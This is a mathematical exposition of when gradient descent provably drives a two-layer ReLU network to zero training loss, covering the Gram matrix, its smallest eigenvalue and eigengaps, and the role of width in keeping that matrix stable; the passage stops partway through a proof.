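# Width, eigenvalue gaps and symmetric initialisation: when gradient descent provably fits a two-layer network

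## The network, the training loss and what a convergence theorem promises

In a two-layer neural network, each unit in a layer of simple units, or neurons, turns the input into one number, and the network outputs a weighted sum of these numbers. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels of a set of examples. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest. The error is generally not a convex function of the weights, so it can have local minima above zero, and general optimisation theory does not guarantee that gradient descent will avoid them. In practice, gradient descent often reaches zero error anyway. Since 2018, researchers have proved that it will do so with high probability for certain two-layer networks.

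In symbols, the network is

f(x) = c · Σ_r a_r σ(w_r·x), with r running from 1 to m.

The input x has d coordinates. Neuron r has a vector w_r of d hidden weights and an output weight a_r. The scale c is fixed, and the width m is the number of neurons. The activation σ is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron is "on" on one side of the hyperplane w_r·x = 0, where it is linear, and "off" on the other side, where it outputs zero. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) proved one of the first convergence theorems for this network in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*. They set c = 1/√m, drew each a_r as +1 or −1 at random, and in their main theorem trained only the md hidden weights.

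The training data are n pairs (x_i, y_i) of an input and a real label, and the squared loss is

L = ½ Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)².

A network interpolates the data when f(x_i) = y_i for every i, which is the same as L = 0. Gradient descent with step size η replaces each w_r by w_r − η ∂L/∂w_r, where

∂L/∂w_r = c · a_r Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) x_i, summed over the examples for which neuron r is on.

So each neuron moves along a combination of the inputs that activate it, weighted by the current errors. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the step size η goes to zero, where the weights move continuously with velocity −∂L/∂w_r. Proofs are shorter in continuous time, so many papers prove a result for gradient flow first and then check that it still holds for a small enough finite step.

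The ReLU has no slope at z = 0, so one has to be chosen. In *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) start from a generalised derivative that allows a set of slopes at the kink, then choose zero, as PyTorch does. They note that when the inputs are orthogonal, any other constant choice fails to give a flow that exists for all time. Du and colleagues instead count a neuron at the kink as on, which gives it a slope of 1. The difference doesn't matter at a Gaussian random start, where the probability that any neuron is exactly at the kink is zero.

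### Why the loss is not convex

If only the output weights were trained, f would be linear in them and the loss would be convex. Training the hidden weights makes the loss non-convex, as a small example shows. Let d = 1, and take the inputs 1 and −1, both with label 1. Use two neurons with output weights 1 and c = 1. The hidden weights (1, −1) fit both examples exactly, one neuron for each. So do (−1, 1), since swapping the two neurons leaves the function unchanged. The midpoint of these two solutions is (0, 0), where the network outputs zero everywhere and the loss is 1. A convex function that is zero at two points cannot be 1 at their midpoint.

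In the same example, gradient flow can get stuck at a bad local minimum. If both hidden weights start positive, neither neuron is on for the input −1, so that training example contributes nothing to the gradient. Gradient flow brings the sum of the two weights to 1, fits the first training example and stops, with a loss of ½ that no small change of the weights can lower. If the starting weights come from a normal distribution, they have the same sign half the time, so half of all runs fail. With m such neurons, gradient flow fails only when all m starting weights share a sign, which has probability 2^(1−m), or about one in a thousand for eleven neurons. The wider network still has the bad minimum, but a random start rarely leads to it.

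Bad minima also occur in less contrived problems. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017) proves that they exist for networks with 6 to 20 neurons, and extends the result to nearly all problems of the same form in high dimension. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) analysed the loss averaged over Gaussian inputs, with labels generated by another ReLU network. Its minima fall into discrete families, and adding neurons changes which of them are stable, so training ends in a bad one less often.

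The weight space of a ReLU network splits into regions, one for each activation pattern (the record of which neurons are on at which training examples). With frozen output weights, each f(x_i) is linear in the hidden weights within a region, so the loss there is a convex quadratic. The non-convexity arises because the quadratic changes at the borders, where neurons switch on or off. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) uses this structure to analyse a single neuron. Once the neuron's activation pattern stops changing, gradient descent on it coincides with gradient descent on a linear model trained on only the active examples.

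With smooth activations, there are no such regions. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, showed that with more parameters than examples the loss is typically non-convex in every neighbourhood of a perfect solution. The solutions generally form a curved surface, whereas the minimisers of a convex function form a convex set, which cannot curve in this way. Arguments from convexity are therefore of little use even near a solution.

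### How many parameters a perfect fit needs

Interpolation means solving n equations, one per example, in md unknowns, which suggests that md must be at least about n for the network to fit arbitrary labels. *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) notes that a network with a piecewise polynomial activation, such as the ReLU, does need on the order of n parameters to match arbitrary real labels at n points.

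In the other direction, Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020), in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*, proved that 4⌈n/d⌉ ReLU neurons are enough if no hyperplane contains more than d of the inputs and each neuron may have its own offset. For each group of d examples, their construction takes a hyperplane that passes through those d inputs and misses all the others, then uses four neurons to build a function that equals v·x at those inputs and zero at the rest. Solving d linear equations in d unknowns then gives v.

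The number of neurons needed depends on the activation and on the size of the weights. *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2020) points out that with a suitable saw-shaped activation, a constant number of neurons can fit generic data to any fixed accuracy. Such constructions are fragile, and if we bound the weights and require a fit with some margin, md must again be roughly of order n.

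These results concern whether good weights exist, but gradient descent also has to reach them from a random start. It is unlikely to reach the weights in the hyperplane construction, because Bubeck and colleagues estimate that on random data their total size is more than n times the smallest that could fit the data. *Towards moderate overparameterization* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2019) reports experiments in which gradient descent seems to fit the data perfectly once the number of parameters, md, exceeds n by a constant factor. Its proof, for smooth activations and typical data, requires md to be of order n².

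### The model case: linear regression

Proofs about networks imitate a calculation for a much simpler model, which Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, use as their starting point. Let f(x) = x·θ, with a single weight vector θ of d coordinates. Stack the inputs as the rows of an n × d matrix X and the labels in a vector y, so that the loss is ½‖Xθ − y‖². Write e = Xθ − y for the vector of errors. The gradient is Xᵀe, and one step of gradient descent gives θ − ηXᵀe. Multiplying by X and subtracting y yields the new errors:

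e_new = (I − ηXXᵀ) e.

The matrix XXᵀ is n × n, and its entries are the inner products between pairs of inputs. It is symmetric, so it has n orthogonal eigenvectors with eigenvalues λ_j ≥ 0. Split e into its components along these eigenvectors. Each step multiplies the j-th component by 1 − ηλ_j, independently of all the others. If η is at most 1 over the largest eigenvalue, every factor lies between 0 and 1, and after k steps

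‖e(k)‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ_min)^k ‖e(0)‖.

If the smallest eigenvalue λ_min is positive, the error shrinks geometrically to zero. Under gradient flow, the j-th component of the error decays as exp(−λ_j t), so components with larger eigenvalues are fitted faster. If a component starts at size s, its share of the loss falls to ε after time log(s²/2ε)/(2λ_j), which follows from the solution given in Xiao (2021), *Eigenspace Restructuring*.

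Suppose there are two training examples whose inputs have length 1 and inner product 0.9, so they are nearly the same. Then XXᵀ has eigenvalue 1.9 for the part of the error that the examples share and 0.1 for the part in which they differ. Gradient flow takes about 2.4 units of time to shrink the shared part a hundredfold and 46 to shrink the other part by the same factor. If the inputs are identical, the second eigenvalue is zero and training cannot fit two different labels. Whenever n exceeds d, XXᵀ has at least n − d zero eigenvalues, and the error along those eigenvectors never changes.

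The best constant step size is 2/(λ_max + λ_min), according to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), but even then convergence is slow when the largest eigenvalue is many times the smallest.

Two further facts about regression matter for networks. First, every update is a linear combination of the rows of X, so gradient descent never changes the part of θ orthogonal to all the inputs, and it ends at the interpolating solution closest to its starting point. Second, the squared length of the gradient is eᵀXXᵀe, which is at least 2λ_min L, so when λ_min is positive the gradient is zero only where the loss is zero.

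This last inequality does not need convexity. Liu and colleagues prove it for any model, with the gradients of the n outputs replacing the rows of X. If the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix that replaces XXᵀ stays above a positive constant throughout a large enough ball around the start, then the ball contains a perfect solution and gradient descent converges to one exponentially fast. For a two-layer network, this matrix is the Gram matrix H. Unlike XXᵀ, H changes during training, and most of the work in the proofs goes into bounding that change.

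### The form of a convergence theorem

The theorem of Du and colleagues has the form that most others share. It assumes four things:

- Every input has length 1, no two inputs are parallel, and the labels are bounded. The condition on parallel inputs makes λ0, the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width Gram matrix, positive.
- The width m is at least a constant times n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³), where δ is the failure probability that one is willing to accept.
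- The hidden weights start as independent standard Gaussian vectors, and the output weights are random signs.
- The step size η is at most a constant times λ0/n².

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the vector u(k) of the network's outputs on the training inputs after k steps satisfies, for every k,

‖u(k) − y‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ0/2)^k ‖u(0) − y‖².

This is the regression bound again, with λ0 in place of λ_min and a slightly worse constant. The data are fixed, and the probability is only over the random initialisation. The rate in the bound does not depend on the width. For a thousand examples, the n⁶ factor in the required width is already 10¹⁸, so the theorem covers no network that anyone could build. But its conditions are only sufficient, and a network that violates them may still train well. The experiments in the same paper used a thousand examples and far narrower networks, and gradient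 descent reduced the loss faster in the wider ones.

Other theorems trade off the same conditions differently. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) requires only m ≥ 4 log(n/δ) neurons, but the inputs must be nearly orthogonal, which for random data means a dimension d of order n² or more. It also requires an initialisation in which each output weight is at least as large as the length of its neuron's hidden weight vector.

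"Training works" can mean three things, so it is easy to read too much into such a theorem. The weakest meaning is that gradient descent approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Du and colleagues wrote in 2018 that, to their knowledge, no one had proved more than this for their problem. The trap in the two-neuron example is a stationary point that leaves half the data unfitted, and Dana and colleagues warn that gradient flow can end in local minimisers that do not interpolate.

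The theorem above proves a stronger result, that the training loss goes to zero. The rest of the discussion is about this result.

Fitting the training data does not guarantee good prediction on new inputs. Popular image classifiers can interpolate their training data even when the labels are replaced with random ones, as *Memorization With Neural Nets* (2023) recalls, and random labels leave nothing to predict. A guarantee about new data also need not rely on the smallest eigenvalue. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) derives prediction guarantees for wide ReLU networks without assuming that this eigenvalue is positive. It avoids the assumption because the eigenvalue tends to zero as the training set grows.

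Proofs of zero training loss rely mainly on three conditions. The network must be wide enough for its number of examples, so that the Gram matrix stays close to its initial value. The smallest eigenvalue of that matrix must stay bounded away from zero, so that the error shrinks in every direction. The eigenvalues need not differ from one another, and for orthogonal inputs of length 1 those of the infinite-width matrix are all equal. The neurons may start in pairs with identical hidden weights and opposite output weights, which makes the initial output exactly zero and the initial error no larger than the labels.

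## The Gram matrix and its eigenvalue gaps

For a two-layer network, the Gram matrix H plays the role that XXᵀ plays in linear regression, and a short calculation gives its entries exactly.

### The error equation

Write u_i for the network's output on training input x_i, and u for the vector of all n outputs. Take the network of Du and colleagues, with c = 1/√m and frozen output weights of ±1, and train it by gradient flow. Instead of following the md weights, Du and colleagues follow the n outputs. By the chain rule,

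du_i/dt = Σ_r (∂u_i/∂w_r) · (dw_r/dt).

The gradient ∂u_i/∂w_r equals a_r x_i/√m if neuron r is on at x_i, and zero if it is off. Gradient flow moves each neuron with velocity dw_r/dt = −Σ_j (u_j − y_j) ∂u_j/∂w_r. Putting this into the chain rule gives

du_i/dt = −Σ_j H_ij (u_j − y_j),

H_ij = (x_i·x_j) × (the share of neurons that are on at both x_i and x_j).

The signs a_r drop out because a_r² = 1. The labels don't change, so in vector form

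d(u − y)/dt = −H(t)(u − y).

This is the error equation. It is exact, with no assumption about the width or about how far the weights have moved.

H_ij is the inner product between the gradients of u_i and u_j, so H is symmetric. For any vector z, zᵀHz is the squared length of the sum of the gradients weighted by the entries of z, so H has no negative eigenvalues. By the error equation, dL/dt is at most −2λ_min(H)·L, so the loss falls exponentially while λ_min(H) stays above a fixed positive number.

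The hidden weights affect H only through the activation pattern, so a neuron can move a long way without changing H if it crosses none of the n hyperplanes w·x_i = 0. If training also changes the output weights, each neuron's contribution to H gains a factor a_r², and the equation adds to H a second matrix with entries (1/m) Σ_r σ(w_r·x_i)σ(w_r·x_j). This second matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so adding it cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue.

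Gradient descent takes finite steps, so a neuron may switch on or off during one. Su and Yang (2019), in *On Learning Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, handled this using the convexity of the ReLU. Over one step, the change in σ(w_r·x_i) lies between two estimates, one using the slope at the start of the step and the other the slope at the end. Each entry of the new error vector therefore lies between the results of two updates of the regression form, e_new = (I − ηH)e. The two versions of H differ only in the neurons that switched during the step.

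### The infinite-width matrix

At the start of training the hidden weights are independent Gaussian vectors, so each entry of H(0) is an average over m independent neurons. As m grows, H(0) approaches its expected value H∞:

H∞_ij = (x_i·x_j) × P(w·x_i ≥ 0 and w·x_j ≥ 0), with w Gaussian.

For inputs of length 1, plane geometry gives the probability. Let θ be the angle between x_i and x_j. Only the part of w in the plane of the two inputs matters, and its direction is uniform on the circle. The neuron is on at x_i for half of these directions and on at x_j for another half, and the two half-circles overlap in an arc of length π − θ. The probability is (π − θ)/(2π). With ρ = x_i·x_j = cos θ, this is the closed form that Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, use:

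H∞_ij = ρ(π − arccos ρ)/(2π).

H∞ depends only on the directions of the neurons, so it is the same for large and small Gaussian starting weights. Every diagonal entry is 1/2, since each neuron is on at a given input with probability 1/2. The average eigenvalue of H∞ is therefore 1/2, so λ0 is at most 1/2. It equals 1/2 only when every off-diagonal entry is zero, which requires every pair of inputs to be orthogonal or exactly opposite.

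Many papers call this matrix, or the function of two inputs that generates it, the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Papers normalise it differently. For example, Su and Yang average the loss over the n examples, which divides the matrix by n.

### How H∞ differs from XXᵀ and from X∗X

Each entry of H∞ is the corresponding entry ρ of XXᵀ times the probability that a neuron is on at both inputs. This factor usually removes the zero eigenvalues that XXᵀ has whenever n exceeds d.

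Three inputs in the plane at angles of 0°, 60° and 120° give XXᵀ eigenvalues of 1.5, 1.5 and 0. The zero eigenvalue arises because x_2 = x_1 + x_3, so a linear model always predicts f(x_2) = f(x_1) + f(x_3) and cannot fit labels that break this rule. The off-diagonal entries of H∞ are 1/6 for the two pairs 60° apart and −1/12 for the pair 120° apart. Its eigenvalues are about 0.70, 0.58 and 0.22, so a wide ReLU network can fit any three labels.

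A series expansion shows where the extra rank comes from. Since π − arccos ρ = π/2 + arcsin ρ,

H∞_ij = ρ/4 + ρ²/(2π) + ρ⁴/(12π) + …,

with positive coefficients throughout and, after the first term, only even powers. If a matrix has no negative eigenvalues, neither do its entrywise powers. Each term in the series thus adds a matrix that cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue, and any single term gives a lower bound on λ0.

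Oymak and Soltanolkotabi use the ρ² term. They form the Khatri-Rao product X∗X, an n × d² matrix whose i-th row lists all the products of two coordinates of x_i. The inner product of rows i and j is ρ², so

λ0 ≥ σ_min(X∗X)²/(2π),

where σ_min is the smallest singular value. The right-hand side is easier to analyse than λ0, and it is the quantity in which they state their conditions on the width. For inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere, σ_min(X∗X) stays above a constant with high probability as long as n is at most a small constant times d². The bound cannot extend much further, because X∗X has only d(d+1)/2 distinct columns. Once n exceeds that number, σ_min(X∗X) is zero, although λ0 may still be positive.

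### Two inputs

With two inputs, H∞ has 1/2 on the diagonal and h = ρ(π − arccos ρ)/(2π) off it. Its eigenvalues are 1/2 + h and 1/2 − h, so λ0 = 1/2 − |h|. The table compares λ0 with the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ, which is 1 − |ρ|, and with the Khatri-Rao bound, which is (1 − ρ²)/(2π).

| Inner product ρ | Smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ | Khatri-Rao bound on λ0 | λ0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.159 | 0.5 |
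| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.115 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.027 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.417 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

As the two inputs approach each other, all three quantities go to zero, but λ0 does so more slowly. For a small angle θ, the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ is about θ²/2, whereas λ0 is about θ/(2π). Neurons whose boundary passes between the two inputs are on at one and off at the other, so changing their weights can change one output without affecting the other. The fraction of such neurons is θ/π, which is proportional to the angle.

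At ρ = −1 the inputs are exactly opposite. A linear model must give them opposite outputs, which is why XXᵀ has a zero eigenvalue. In a ReLU network, with probability one, no neuron is active at both inputs, so the off-diagonal entry of the ReLU Gram matrix is zero and λ0 has its largest possible value. For two inputs at any obtuse angle, λ0 is above 0.41.

The example also limits λ0 for larger data sets, because the smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is never larger than that of the 2 × 2 block formed by any two rows and the matching columns. A single pair of inputs with inner product 0.99 therefore keeps λ0 at or below 0.027, regardless of the number or spread of the other inputs. Near-duplicates are common in real data sets, so λ0 is often small in practice.

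### When the smallest eigenvalue is positive

Du and colleagues prove that λ0 is positive when no two inputs are parallel. They assign to each input x_i a function φ_i of the weight vector w, equal to x_i where w·x_i ≥ 0 and to zero elsewhere. H∞_ij is the average of φ_i(w)·φ_j(w) over Gaussian w, so if λ0 were zero, there would be numbers z_1, …, z_n, not all zero, for which Σ z_i φ_i(w) is zero for almost every w.

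Each φ_i is constant except for a jump of x_i across the hyperplane w·x_i = 0. If no two inputs are parallel, these n hyperplanes are all different, and the i-th contains a point that lies on none of the others. Crossing it at that point changes the sum by z_i x_i. But the sum is zero on both sides, so z_i = 0. This holds for every i, which contradicts the assumption.

The condition on parallel inputs rules out opposite pairs, which the two-input example showed to be harmless. With many such pairs, though, the exclusion matters. For any number z, σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, so

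f(x) − f(−x) = c Σ_r a_r w_r·x,

which is linear in x at any width. Take the three inputs at 0°, 60° and 120° again and add their opposites. The difference f(x_2) − f(−x_2) must now equal the sum of the corresponding differences for x_1 and x_3, so no network of this form can fit six arbitrary labels, and λ0 is zero. Adapting the proof to opposite pairs gives the exact condition. λ0 is positive when no input is repeated and, if we take one input from each opposite pair, the chosen inputs are linearly independent. In particular, there can be at most d opposite pairs. Giving each neuron an offset removes the restriction, because an offset amounts to appending a constant coordinate to every input, and the extended inputs are no longer opposite.

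### How small λ0 can be

The rate of convergence and the required width both depend on the size of λ0, so knowing that λ0 is positive is not enough for a useful theorem. Lower bounds on λ0 come from the separation Δ of the data, the smallest distance from any input to another input or to another input's negative.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi proved that λ0 ≥ Δ/(100n²) for inputs of length 1. The factor n² makes this bound tiny for large data sets even when the inputs are well separated. Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024), in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, removed the direct dependence on n. For d ≥ 3, their result implies that

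λ0 ≥ C·Δ² / (1 + d·log(1/Δ)/log d)³

for a universal constant C, with no assumption about the distribution of the data.

The (i, j) entry of the co-activation matrix is the probability that a random neuron is on at both x_i and x_j. H∞ is the entrywise product of this matrix with XXᵀ. For inputs of length 1, an inequality due to Schur implies that λ0 is at least the smallest eigenvalue of the co-activation matrix.

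Suppose each input has a number z_i, with Σ z_i² = 1, and let S be the sum of the z_i over the inputs at which a random neuron is on. The smallest eigenvalue is the minimum mean of S² over all choices of z. It is small if some choice of z makes S close to zero for almost every neuron. This happens when two inputs are a small angle θ apart. If their z values are 1/√2 and −1/√2 and all others are zero, S is non-zero only for neurons whose boundary falls between the two inputs.

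Karhadkar and colleagues treat the sum as a function of the neuron's direction and expand it in spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart to sine waves of increasing frequency. Summing over a half-space multiplies each harmonic by a known factor. Harmonics up to a frequency that depends on Δ and d, but not on n, are enough to distinguish points that are Δ apart. The factors for these harmonics give the bound.

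For inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere, the separation shrinks as n grows. There are about n²/2 pairs, and each lies within distance r with probability proportional to r^(d−1), so the closest pair is about n^(−2/(d−1)) apart. Up to logarithmic factors, Karhadkar and colleagues place the smallest eigenvalue between n^(−4/(d−1)) and n^(−2/(d−1)). For a million examples, these powers are 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶ when d = 3, about 0.004 and 0.06 when d = 11, and about 0.58 and 0.76 when d = 101. The eigenvalue stays roughly constant as n grows only if d grows at least as fast as log n. Their kernel includes the output-layer gradients, but the lower bound comes from the hidden layer alone, and removing the output layer can only lower the eigenvalue, so both bounds also hold for λ0.

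Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar (2020), in *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied ReLU networks of any depth on random data with mean zero, such as Gaussian inputs or inputs uniform on a sphere. If the inputs are scaled to length 1 and n grows no faster than some fixed power of d, the smallest eigenvalue stays above a positive constant with high probability in high dimension.

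The idea for two layers comes from the series for H∞, which contains every even power of the inner product ρ with a positive coefficient. For two random unit vectors, ρ is about 1/√d in size, so ρ^r is about d^(−r/2). In the matrix with entries ρ^r, the off-diagonal entries in one row then add up to at most about n·d^(−r/2). If n is well below d^(r/2), this sum is small compared with the diagonal entry of 1, and the smallest eigenvalue is close to 1. A large enough even r therefore covers any polynomial growth of n, but the coefficient of ρ^r shrinks as r grows, and so does the resulting lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of H∞.

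A network of finite width has to reproduce these eigenvalues at its random initialisation. Nguyen and colleagues showed that one hidden layer of about n neurons, up to logarithmic factors, is enough, wherever it is in the network. Karhadkar and colleagues describe a result by Bombari, Amani and Mondelli for deep networks with smooth activations, where about √n neurons suffice. The number of parameters is then close to n, but the input dimension must be at least of order √n. These results describe the Gram matrix before training begins. A convergence proof also has to control how the matrix changes during training, which can require a much larger width.

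### Which parts of the labels gradient descent fits first

λ0 gives the rate for the slowest component of the error. The other eigenvalues determine how fast the loss falls for a particular set of labels.

Suppose that the network is very wide and that its initial weights are small, so that H stays close to H∞ and the initial output is close to zero. The error then starts at about −y, and Arora and colleagues proved that after k steps

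L ≈ ½‖(I − ηH∞)^k y‖² = ½ Σ_j (1 − ηλ_j)^(2k) (v_j·y)²,

where v_j is the eigenvector of H∞ with eigenvalue λ_j. As in linear regression, gradient descent first fits the part of the labels that lies along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.

For two inputs with inner product 0.9, the Gram matrix has eigenvalue 0.885 for the eigenvector (1, 1)/√2 and 0.115 for (1, −1)/√2. Gradient flow takes about 5 units of time to shrink the error a hundredfold if both labels are 1, and about 40 if the labels are 1 and −1.

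Arora and colleagues used the formula to explain why networks take longer to fit random labels than true ones, as earlier work had observed. They trained on two classes of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and two classes of CIFAR, a set of small photographs. They compared the true labels with random labels and with a worst case, in which the label vector is the eigenvector for λ0. The true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and gradient descent fitted them fastest. A bound based on λ0 alone gives the same rate for all labels, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

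The same decomposition measures how far the weights must travel. If H stayed fixed at H∞, the squared distance from the start to the solution that gradient descent finds would be

yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y = Σ_j (v_j·y)²/λ_j.

In the example, yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y is 2.3 for equal labels and 17 for opposite ones. Arora and colleagues proved that, for a wide enough network and a loss that changes no faster than the prediction does, the error on new data is at most about the square root of 2yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y/n. Labels that lie along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues are slow to fit, require the weights to move further and have a weaker guarantee on new data.

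### The objection to rates based on the smallest eigenvalue

Su and Yang pointed out that guarantees based on λ0 become vacuous as the data set grows. In the notation used here, the reason lies in the step size as much as in λ0. As in regression, the step size is limited to 1/λ_max, where λ_max is now the largest eigenvalue of H∞. H∞ is the sum of XXᵀ/4 and matrices without negative eigenvalues. XXᵀ has trace n, spread over at most d non-zero eigenvalues, so λ_max is at least n/(4d). Since λ0 is at most 1/2, one step multiplies the slowest component by at least

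1 − λ0/λ_max ≥ 1 − 2d/n.

For a million examples in 100 dimensions, this factor is at least 0.9998, and halving the slowest component takes at least 3,400 steps. For random data, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi guarantee a rate of 1 − c₁d/n for a constant c₁, which is of the same order. The theorem of Du and colleagues allows only a much smaller step size, of order λ0/n², so its rate is correspondingly slower.

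Su and Yang state the result for H/n, the matrix for the averaged loss. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution in a fixed dimension, the eigenvalues of H/n converge, as n grows, to those of an integral operator. This operator maps a function g to the function whose value at x is the average of K(x, s)g(s) over random inputs s, where K(x, s) is the formula for H∞_ij with x·s in place of ρ. Its infinitely many eigenvalues tend to zero, so the smallest eigenvalue of H/n also tends to zero as n grows. The largest eigenvalues converge to positive numbers, so a rate based on them does not degrade as n grows, but it applies only to labels in the span of the corresponding eigenvectors.

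### Targets in the leading eigenspaces

The labels in Su and Yang's analysis come from a function, the target, with y_i = f*(x_i). They list the distinct eigenvalues of the operator in decreasing order, μ_1 > μ_2 > …, and split the target into its components in the corresponding eigenspaces. Suppose that the first ℓ eigenspaces contain the whole target. With probability at least 1 − 3δ over the data and the initial weights, the root-mean-square training error after t steps is then at most

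(1 − ¾μ_ℓ)^t + 16√(2 log(2/δ)) / ((μ_ℓ − μ_{ℓ+1})√n).

The rate in the first term depends on the target and the input distribution, but not on n. If part of the target lies outside the first ℓ eigenspaces, a third term appears, proportional to the largest value of that part.

The eigengap μ_ℓ − μ_{ℓ+1} matters because gradient descent works with the n × n matrix rather than the operator, and sampling n inputs perturbs the eigenvectors as well as the eigenvalues. If a diagonal 2 × 2 matrix has eigenvalues that differ by g, adding a small number e to both off-diagonal entries rotates the eigenvectors by half the angle whose tangent is 2e/g. With e = 0.01, the rotation is about 6° if g = 0.1 and 32° if g = 0.01.

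In the same way, if μ_ℓ and μ_{ℓ+1} are close, the sampling error can mix the two eigenspaces, which puts part of the target in directions that gradient descent fits slowly. The sampling error is of order 1/√n, and dividing it by the gap gives the second term in the bound. Equal eigenvalues within the first ℓ eigenspaces cause no problem, since only the combined span of these eigenspaces matters. The theorem therefore needs only the gap between μ_ℓ, the last eigenvalue that the target involves, and μ_{ℓ+1}.

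A width of order n log n neurons is enough to reach this error for a fixed target and a fixed input distribution. The factor n arises because a network with m random neurons reproduces the kernel up to an error of about 1/√m, which must not exceed the sampling error of order 1/√n. Su and Yang start the neurons in cancelling pairs and stop training after a number of steps proportional to log n, because the width their proof needs grows with the training time.

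The guarantee is weaker than interpolation because it covers only the steps before the stopping time and leaves a root-mean-square error of order 1/√n. Over training, the bound on the summed loss L falls from order n to a constant rather than zero. The advantage is that the proof never uses the smallest eigenvalue.

The constants are large. Suppose the inputs are uniform on the sphere in ten dimensions and the target is linear. The linear functions form the top eigenspace, with eigenvalue 1/(4d) = 0.025. The next eigenvalue, for the constant functions, is about 0.017, so the gap is about 0.008. The theorem requires n to exceed 256 log(2/δ) divided by the squared gap, which is about 20 million examples for δ = 0.01. The required width contains the factor 1/μ_ℓ⁴, about 2.6 million here, as well as n log n.

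Networks train much better in experiments than these numbers would imply. Su and Yang trained networks with 2,000 neurons on 1,000 examples and saw the error fall steadily for random linear and quadratic targets. Quadratic targets took longer to fit than linear ones, and both took longer in higher dimensions, as expected from the eigenvalues.

Some targets lie entirely in the eigenspace with eigenvalue zero. The calculation with opposite inputs showed that a ReLU network without offsets is linear apart from a part that stays the same when x changes sign. For uniform inputs on the sphere, the eigenvalues for odd polynomials of degree three and higher, with their lower-degree parts removed, are therefore zero. For their result on polynomial targets, Su and Yang add an offset to each neuron, which makes the eigenvalue positive for every degree.

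### Noisy labels need the small eigenvalues

Restricting attention to the leading eigenspaces does not help if the labels are noisy and training has to fit them exactly. Independent noise spreads evenly over all n eigenvectors, and the eigenvalues of H∞/n sum to 1/2, so most of them are of order 1/n or smaller. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, used this to show that under gradient flow on the averaged loss with any fixed, bounded kernel, fitting a fixed fraction of the noise takes an expected time of order at least n. The bound holds even if the stopping time is chosen after seeing the data.

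The eigenvalues also depend on how the neurons start, and Park and colleagues exploit this. They give a small fraction of the neurons Gaussian weights. Each of the others starts on only within a small cap of the sphere around a random centre. If the training inputs are far enough apart, no cap contains two of them, so these local neurons contribute only to the diagonal of the expected Gram matrix. That matrix is then

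p(G + rI),

where p is the fraction of Gaussian neurons, G is their own Gram matrix and r is a positive number set by the size of the caps and the value of p. Every eigenvalue is at least pr, for any data set with the required separation.

This design is meant to predict accurately after fitting noisy labels, but it makes training slow. For n random inputs to fall into separate caps, each cap's area has to shrink roughly as 1/n². The floor pr shrinks at the same rate, and the training time in their theorem grows as n³, up to logarithmic factors.

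## How width keeps the Gram matrix stable

The error equation implies that the loss falls exponentially as long as the smallest eigenvalue of H(t) stays above a fixed positive number. But the neurons have to move to fit the labels, and a neuron that moves may switch on or off at some training inputs, which changes H. Du and colleagues proved that in a wide enough network the neurons can fit the labels without moving far enough to change H much.

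This works because of the output scale c = 1/√m. The gradient for one neuron contains the factor 1/√m, so the neuron moves a distance of order 1/√m. Its contribution to the output contains the same factor, so the movement changes the output by order 1/m. The total change from all m neurons therefore does not shrink with the width. In a network four times as wide, each neuron moves half as far and the outputs change just as much.

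### The five steps of the proof

Let e = u − y be the vector of errors. For a matrix M, ‖M‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which M stretches any vector. If two symmetric matrices differ by a matrix of norm s, their smallest eigenvalues differ by at most s. The proof starts from λ0, the smallest eigenvalue of H∞, and allows for two losses of λ0/4 each.

At the start of training, H(0) is close to H∞. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of m independent terms strays from its mean, puts all n² entries within 4√(log(n/δ)/m) of their expected values with probability at least 1 − δ. The spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so

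‖H(0) − H∞‖ ≤ 4n√(log(n/δ)/m).

The right-hand side is at most λ0/4 once m reaches 256 n² log(n/δ)/λ0². The smallest eigenvalue of H(0) is then at least 3λ0/4.

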